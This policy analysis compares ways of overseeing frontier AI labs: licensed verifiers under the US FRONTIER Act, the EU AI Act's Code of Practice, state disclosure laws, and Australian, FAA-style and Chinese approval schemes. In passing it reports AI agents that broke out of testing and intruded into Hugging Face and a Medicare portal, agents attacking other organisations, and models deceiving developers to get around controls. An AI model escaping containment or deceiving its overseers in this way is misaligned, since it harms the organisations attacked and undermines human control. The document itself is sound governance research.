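The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest labs to use licensed verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It provides for two kinds of check.

A lab with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A lab with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. Many existing laws are weaker for lacking this second check. When Tarnfield raised its risk threshold nine days before a release, it could still claim to be following its framework, but an IVO could have found the new threshold too high.

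The IVO would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This test is loose, because a lab that expects its model to cure diseases could use it to justify a great deal of risk.

The procedure is tighter. The lab must give the IVO access to its unredacted records, systems and staff, including for models it uses only internally. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the lab and the Commerce Department at the same time, which makes it harder for the lab to negotiate the wording first. The lab has 14 days to say what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and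 the Secretary can suspend the model.

A lab that refused access or failed to respond would face fines of up to $1 million a day. The fine for a two-week violation would be at most $14 million, a small fraction of what Tarnfield gained by skipping its evaluation. The bill sets no direct fine for rejecting the IVO's advice, and leaves the rules on when corrective action is compulsory to later regulations.

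The public would get a redacted report within 30 days. Federal or state officials could demand a review if the redactions seemed excessive, but a campaign group could not. Members of the public could report a safety incident confidentially, though the department would have no duty to review what they sent.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted the IVO model in several states, also welcomed the bill.

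LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its prospects changed in November, when Democrats won both houses, taking the Senate 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as examples of what that clause targeted.

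On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would preserve stricter state laws. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the final verifier provisions are uncertain. Representative Ted Lieu, a newly elected member of the House Democratic leadership, is drafting a competing bill on testing and auditing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

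The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before new members take their seats in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Whether labs would pick the most lenient verifier

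The four verifier designs differ in what they require, but all of them let the lab choose who checks it.

| Design | Must a lab use it? | What the lab gains or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Yes | Needs a licensed regulator to operate |
| Private governance | No | Protection from lawsuits over misuse |
| S.B. 813 | No | An audit counts as evidence of care |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yes, the largest labs | Fines for refusing access or failing to respond |

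A lab would usually prefer a quick and friendly check, which gives a verifier that wants to keep its clients a reason to provide one. There is good evidence of this problem in other industries. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose their own garage. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and garages that failed cars lost customers. Similarly, Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as a third large rating agency gained market share, ratings of company debt rose and became worse at predicting default.

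Suppose a verifier has three client labs that each pay it $20 million a year. If it fails the framework of one of them, Tarnfield, it estimates a 30% chance that Tarnfield will switch to another verifier, an expected loss of $6 million a year. If it wrongly passes the framework, it risks losing its licence and all $60 million a year. The verifier therefore expects to earn more by wrongly passing the framework unless the chance of losing its licence is above 10%.

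The simplest response to the problem is to withdraw licences. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended a proper fix. The department could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, which would make faulty findings more likely to be discovered. But the bill removes another deterrent by protecting IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct.

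Stricter licensing of private verifiers can delay approvals, as it did for medical devices in Europe. Manufacturers there choose among private certifiers that governments have approved. In 2012, journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph made up a dangerous hip implant and found certifiers that seemed willing to approve it. The EU then made every certifier apply again under stricter rules. Few had qualified by the time those rules took effect, which created a backlog of devices awaiting approval, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines by several years.

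The threat to withdraw a licence is also less believable when there are few verifiers. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its conviction over the Enron scandal, leaving four large firms to audit most big companies. When prosecutors caught one of them, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters, they settled with it in 2005, and many observers thought they feared reducing the four to three. If only two or three firms can assess a frontier model, the Commerce Department would have the same reason to avoid withdrawing a licence.

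Assigning the verifier deals with the problem more directly. A verifier that Tarnfield can't dismiss has no client to lose by being strict, so even a small chance of losing its licence should deter it from leniency. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from an advocacy group, would build up to this in three phases:

1. Government examiners do all the checking, because no healthy market in verifiers exists yet.
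2. The government and a verifier chosen by the lab each examine the lab in every area of risk.
3. The lab chooses one verifier and the government assigns a second.

A marked difference between the two assessments would trigger a review, and a verifier found to have acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The government alone would decide whether a lab's framework was good enough. ARI would not protect labs from lawsuits if they passed, so they would gain less from a lenient verifier.

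ARI would also route fees through a fund run by the regulator, which has some support from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. And it would cap the share of a verifier's income that can come from one lab. In the example above, a verifier with ten clients paying $6 million each would expect to lose only $1.8 million by failing Tarnfield, and the break-even chance would drop from 10% to 3%. But a 10% cap requires at least ten clients of similar size, and there may not be ten labs large enough to need a verifier, so ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

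Private governance relies on members to police each other instead. If one member's safety failure leads the government to decertify the whole body, every member loses its protection from lawsuits, so each has a reason to insist on strict rules. Thomas observes that this incentive is weak in a body with few members, and proposes a minimum size. The threat of decertification also gives members a reason to help the lab at fault hide its failure. A government might also be unwilling to punish three careful labs for the conduct of a fourth.

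### How much power a private body can hold

American constitutional law limits the powers Congress can give private companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission decided. Since then, the main question has been whether the private body is truly subordinate to a public one. Thomas would therefore give the supervising agency the final say over both rules and penalties.

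US courts have disagreed over how closely a government agency must supervise a private regulator of horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority power to write national safety rules for the sport. A federal appeals court struck the scheme down in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the authority's rules but not change them. Congress quickly gave the commission power to change them. In 2024 the same court accepted the amended rule-making but objected to the authority's enforcement powers, while two other appeals courts viewed the scheme more favourably. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider, after it upheld a telephone subsidy fund that relies on a private administrator.

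FINRA has had trouble with enforcement too. In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred it from expelling a Utah broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body can't put a company out of business on its own authority.

An AI regulator that suspended a dangerous model would face the same objection, when a delay could do the most harm. Congress could avoid this by having the private body recommend a suspension and a public official order it the same day. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO can likewise only report, advise and refer, while the Secretary of Commerce issues the order. Licensed verifiers are therefore legally safer than an SRO with its own power to punish.

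The EU has a comparable limit. In *Meroni* (1958), its Court of Justice allowed institutions to delegate clearly defined executive powers that a public authority can review, but not broad discretion over policy. A European verifier could probably check whether a lab had run a required test, but deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable would be much harder to delegate.

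## Writing a code with the labs under a statute

The EU keeps final decisions with a public authority but lets labs help write the detail. Its AI Act places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting labs, civil society and others. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, organised the drafting and, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on these models.

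### How the Act and the Code fit together

Article 53 of the Act covers all general-purpose models. A developer must document how it trained and tested the model, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. The developer must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is acceptable.

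Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply this detail. It also gave labs a reason to co-operate, because the Commission could have imposed common rules if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025. The Commission and the member states judged the Code adequate one day before that deadline.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models and contains ten commitments. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also use outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and send the AI Office a first report of a serious cyber breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

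A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office then concentrates on whether the company follows the Code, and the Commission has to take the company's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, so it may still have to go through the Code in detail. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information.

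Signing the code neither proves compliance nor creates a legal presumption of it. The Act gives that presumption only to companies that follow a harmonised standard or common specifications adopted by the Commission. A company that signs and then ignores a commitment has to show that it met the underlying duty in some other way, just like a company that never signed.

### Who signed and who refused

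About two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, had signed the Code by the time the duties began in August 2025. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant developers of advanced models have signed and are implementing the Code, but it gives no figures on how well they are doing so.

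Google signed despite complaining that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It said the other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Neither Meta nor xAI is known to have changed its position by early December 2026.

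A company's signature on the Code reveals little about its safety practices. xAI signed the safety chapter and then got an F in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. Mistral signed the whole Code, but the index found no published safety framework from it. Neither fact establishes a breach, partly because the index doesn't measure compliance with the Code. The Code also requires signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral could therefore have given the AI Office a full framework that no outsider has seen.

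### Following one commitment from text to evidence

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter covers who inside a lab is responsible for systemic risk. It is less technical than the commitments on testing, but it shows that evidence about a lab's conduct is harder to obtain than evidence about its policies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment's three measures and offers a checklist for the first. Suppose that Tarnfield, the invented lab from the earlier examples, has signed the Code.

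1. **Assigning responsibility.** Measure 8.1 requires Tarnfield to define and allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the system functions. Tarnfield must describe the allocation in its safety framework. An official can check this by reading the framework.
2. **Providing resources.** Measure 8.2 requires Tarnfield to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The framework can promise this, but an official would need budgets, staffing records and logs of computing time to confirm it.
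3. **Using the authority.** Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. The best evidence is what happened when someone raised an alarm, which an official would have to reconstruct from internal messages, staff surveys and records of decisions.

Tarnfield could satisfy the first measure with two pages of text, but the framework would not show whether its risk staff received the resources they asked for. For example, the head of risk might ask for 5,000 hours of computing time to investigate strange behaviour in an agent, and the product team, busy preparing a release, might give her 200.

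The same question arises about OpenAI, whose on-call staff let a cyber evaluation continue after an alert in June, before the Hugging Face intrusion. To judge whether OpenAI had met Commitment 8, an official would want to know whether those staff could reach the person responsible for the risk and whether anyone on duty could have stopped the test. The official could not learn either from OpenAI's framework.

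The AI Office may also struggle to interview anyone. Mondaq describes powers to question people and inspect premises, but these apply to certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a lab builds on its own model. For the models themselves, its main tools are requests for documents and access to the model.

### The enforcement ladder

The AI Office usually begins with informal talks, which the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Its formal powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. The table shows which of these powers the Office is known to have used by early December 2026.

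| Step | Legal basis | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | AI Office practice | Since 2025 |
| Request for information | Article 91 | From August 2026 |
| Evaluation of a model | Article 92 | None |
| Order to comply or reduce a risk | Article 93 | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Article 93 | None |
| Fine | Article 101 | None |

The AI Office can evaluate a model by testing it directly or appointing independent experts to do so. It can do this if a company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how a company must give access and how it can defend itself against a fine. The Commission was still building its own secure test environments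 in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so evaluations may not have been fully available.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined half that amount, although any fine has to be proportionate.

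Article 101 applies the 3% ceiling to companies that ignore requests or deny access too, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower ceiling for these failures, 1% or €7.5 million. A lower ceiling could give a lab a reason to withhold documents that would expose it to a larger fine.

The Commission's fines may be much smaller than the maximum. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms that allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. Lawfare puts 3% of the turnover of Google's parent company at over €9 billion, so the fine was less than 0.3% of turnover. A fine of 0.3% would cost Tarnfield $180 million, less than half of what it gained by skipping its evaluation.

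Restricting or withdrawing the model is a stronger threat, but European companies that had built products on it would also lose access, and the Commission would presumably hear from them before acting.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to the weekend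 of 29 and 30 August.

The companies had to answer the requests, although a request was not an accusation. There has also been confusion about whether a reply was compulsory. The requests were headed "Simple request for information", and the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, used almost the same words when he declined to name the recipients, as TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports. A company may ignore a simple request about some AI systems, but requests to model developers fall under Article 91, which obliges the company to supply the information. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said that such requests would become "mandatory" in August 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

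More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests for information. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor models after release. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published the required summary and had stayed out of the informal talks.

The missing training-data summaries are the closest thing to a public compliance result so far. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* had already found several large developers slow to publish theirs. But a missing summary is not always a breach, because developers have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply.

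OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations. The AI Office thought the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

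Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code more than a year earlier. A reporting duty depends on the lab's own monitoring, because a lab can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

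By early December 2026, the AI Office had not announced whether any lab complied with the safety duties. The companies had answered the August requests, and officials were still analysing the replies in November. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic or any other signatory has met its commitments.

### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, the outcome may depend on when the Act begins to apply to a model. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing.

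A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a middle position. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, oddly, a lab would have no duty to contain a model under test until containment had failed.

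The Commission's better argument for a wider reading is that Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use, and that under the Code they should assess risk over the model's whole life. But both provisions concern models that reach the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that drove the Hugging Face intrusion, so the prototype might never have counted as a model under the Act. OpenAI signed the Code, but a voluntary code can't give the Commission powers it lacks under the Act.

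If the lawyers are right, EU law has the same gap as any rule that applies only once a model is released. Legislators could close the gap by amending the exemption, probably faster than the courts could decide what the exemption means.

### The slower route through standards bodies

Under the Act, labs can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. A lab that met the standard would be presumed to comply with those duties. The main organisations that write such standards are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries.

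The Commission requests a standard, and a technical committee drafts it. National bodies then collect comments and vote. The presumption of conformity takes effect only after the Commission has checked the result and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This process gives more people a formal say than the Code's drafting did, but a delay at any stage can hold up the whole standard.

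The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the 2025 deadlines. Companies complained that they would have to comply without knowing what compliance involved, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties themselves. Legislators agreed:

| High-risk duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
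| Uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Companies help write these standards through the national bodies. A company that would have to follow a standard gains time if the committee is slow, so it has little reason to hurry. This doesn't prove that any company caused the delay.

The Code was also about ten weeks late, but the duties on models started on schedule. Drafting took less than a year because the experts didn't need every national body to agree, and because the Commission could have written the rules itself if the experts had failed. For high-risk systems, nothing was ready in time to replace the missing standards. The Act allows the Commission to write common specifications in such cases, but legislators postponed the duties instead.

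Frontier AI changes too quickly for a three-year standard-setting process. A standard requested when GPT-4 was new would have contained little about agents that break out of a test and attack other companies.

### Whether the labs are defining their own duties

Supporters of co-regulation argue that it combines the labs' expertise with the state's power to punish. It also solves a problem that undermines voluntary pledges. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because rivals had made no similar promise. In the EU, a lab that withdraws from the Code still has to meet Article 55, and so does a rival that never signed.

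The Code can also make a vague duty firmer. Article 55 requires labs to attack their own models in testing but does not require outsiders to do it. The Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions, so Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some merit. But when Virkkunen described the August requests, she called the use of outside experts an obligation under the Act itself. If a court agreed, Meta might have to hire outside evaluators even though it refused to sign the Code. Legislators in New York and California removed a similar requirement from their bills, so the Code may have secured outside evaluation in Europe that the American statutes did not.

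The opposing argument is that labs still decide the most important question, how much risk is too much. Under the Code, each signatory sets its own levels of acceptable risk and explains why they are appropriate. Just Security proposed a test of whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. The five-day deadline for reporting a breach passes that test, but the risk levels mostly don't.

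Some politicians also feared that the drafting had weakened the law. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that the third draft made it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final version requires labs to consider such risks when they decide what to assess, but the only risks they must always assess are the four named ones.

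Much then depends on whether the AI Office can challenge a lab's reasoning. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. In November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The signatories want stricter enforcement, so they have reason to stress the weaknesses, but Virkkunen's account of learning about incidents from the press supports them.

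The AI Office is also in an awkward position, because it organised the Code, helped to judge it adequate, and now decides whether labs comply. If a lab followed the Code and its model still caused serious harm, the AI Office would have to consider whether the text it had overseen was too weak.

The argument that labs define their own duties is therefore partly right, but it applies even more strongly to a private pledge, where no official can reject a lab's definition. Suppose again that Tarnfield raised its risk threshold nine days before releasing a model. Under the Code, it would have to send the AI Office the revised framework within five working days and justify the change. The AI Office could ask questions, test the model, and eventually order Tarnfield to restrict or withdraw it. But Tarnfield wouldn't need approval before the release, and the framework might arrive only two days beforehand,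 so customers would probably be using the model before the AI Office had finished reading the framework.

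## Setting and enforcing the rules through the state

Under the EU's Code, the AI Office can question a lab's safety framework but can't delay a release while it reviews the framework. State-led designs can give officials less power than this or much more. A disclosure law requires labs to publish their practices and report incidents. A dedicated regulator can also update the rules and check that labs follow them. Under an approval system, a lab may not release a model until officials have approved it.

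### Disclosure laws in three American states

California's S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any "frontier developer" that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall only on large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

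1. Publish a safety framework on ten topics, including its risk thresholds, the security of its model weights and the risks of models it uses only internally, and then comply with it.
2. Review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.
3. Publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.
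4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
5. Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a danger to the attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That penalty would not have deterred Tarnfield, the invented lab from the earlier examples. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

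New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". CSIS notes that the final version dropped whistleblower protection and a ban on releasing high-risk models. The Act now requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

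New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can impose further reporting and publication duties by regulation, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California has no equivalent. The RAISE Act is a disclosure law, but the new office gives the state the beginnings of a regulator. Large developers will also have to register and pay a share of the oversight costs before they can develop or run a frontier model in the state, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

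Illinois went furthest by requiring a yearly independent audit. The governor signed S.B. 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The table draws on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and, for the last row, on AGORA, Wiley and the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

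| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
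| First official summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

All three laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, with over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only other incident that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California and Illinois exclude such deception if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

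The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, and the damage was evidently far below $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it to California only if the agents' behaviour counted as deception of that kind, which lawyers could argue either way. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a September Mission Local report headlined "California's first AI-safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks". Under the EU's Code, by contrast, a serious cyber breach is reportable even if nobody is hurt.

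### Turning existing practice into law

Much of what these laws require was already common among the leading labs. S.B. 53 states that the major developers had made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other labs already followed. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly analysis.

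Illinois legislators amended their AI accountability bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the amendments clarified what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Legislators also delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

There is a reasonable case for writing labs' existing practices into law. A statute can bring a lagging lab up to the level of its peers and stop a lab from abandoning a practice altogether when a rival pulls ahead. But such a law won't make the most careful labs more careful, and it may not even hold them to their promises.

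Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that the company now keeps its compliance framework for S.B. 53 and other legal requirements separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and can go beyond the law. S.B. 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If Anthropic broke a promise made only in the voluntary policy, the attorney general would probably have to show that the company had made a materially false statement, which is harder than showing that it had failed to follow its framework.

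Anthropic removed its pause pledge from its voluntary policy less than eight weeks after S.B. 53 took effect. Moving the pledge into the document the law requires would have protected it only modestly, since a lab can also rewrite that document if it publishes a justification within 30 days, and the justification doesn't have to be good.

### Australia's plan for a regulator

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI and propose a new regulator to enforce them. The country's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for companies that want to operate in Australia:

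- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

The last duty is the main difference from S.B. 53. It implies that the government will keep revising the rules, so a lab could not satisfy the law indefinitely with a framework it wrote in the first year. The first duty would also cover models still in development, which could include a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

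Most of the details are undecided. The government has published no draft bill or start date, and it has not said which companies count as frontier AI companies. It promises "significant penalties" but gives no amount. It also has to decide what counts as a serious risk or a reportable incident, what "rapidly" means, and how much access independent evaluators will get. A parliamentary committee had recommended each of the six duties in October, and its full report was due by 30 November.

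The plan responds partly to the OpenAI agent that got into a Medicare statistics portal in June. The government called the company's disclosure inadequate. One of the 18 recommendations from the government's review of the incident was to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. If Parliament made this reporting compulsory, labs would have to report many events that the American definitions exclude because nobody was hurt.

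A strict reporting duty can also give a lab a reason to stay silent. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a law requiring it to disclose training data if the penalty is smaller than the copyright or privacy liability that disclosure would expose it to. The same could happen with safety incidents. Suppose Tarnfield faces a $1 million fine for hiding an incident and expects $30 million in lawsuits if it reports one. It will be tempted to hide the incident unless it thinks the truth will come out anyway.

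Australia may deal with this through "limited use protections", which restrict how the authorities can use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that disclosed it. The government has agreed to explore similar protections for incident reports, but its plan for the new law doesn't mention them. Such protections would encourage companies to be candid with officials but might do little for Tarnfield, whose main fear is private lawsuits.

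### Approval before release

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a US federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral. An Anthropic policy plan, reposted by morpheos137 in *Anthropic being a good citizen or pushing ideology?*, covers transparency, independent evaluation and government authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments.

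The FAA approves an airliner before it can carry passengers. It first agrees with the manufacturer which safety rules apply to the design and how the manufacturer will prove the design meets each one, for instance by calculation or a test flight. The manufacturer then produces most of the proof, and the agency reviews it. The FAA also approves the factory and issues a certificate for each aircraft, and it can ground every aircraft of that type if a fault appears later.

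For Tarnfield, this would mean agreeing a list of tests and passing marks with the agency in advance. Tarnfield could no longer raise its own risk threshold nine days before a release, because the agency would control it. Deciding what the threshold should be is harder. Aviation rules draw on a century of accident investigations, whereas nobody has investigated a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. Approving a new airliner also takes years, while a lab may release several models in a single year.

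The FAA's record shows how an approval agency can come to depend on the companies it oversees. It lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, partly because it can't match their expertise. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 Max with flight-control software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Investigators later found that Boeing had not properly informed the agency of changes to the software. The FAA grounded the model for 20 months, so the power to withdraw approval worked, but only after both crashes and after other countries had acted.

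The White House briefly considered something similar for AI. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were studying an order that would allow the release of such models only once they were "proven safe". The order President Trump issued in June merely invited companies to give the government early access, according to CSIS.

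### China's filing system

China already has something close to approval before release, though mainly for other risks. Under rules in force since August 2023, any company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Although this is formally a filing rather than a licence, in practice officials in the regulator's provincial office review the documents and test the model, and the company can't launch until the national office accepts the filing. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

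The detailed requirements come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its members include companies as well as government bodies and research institutes, so industry helps write the tests even in this strongly state-led system. TC260 published its requirements in 2024, and they formed the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get its filing accepted.

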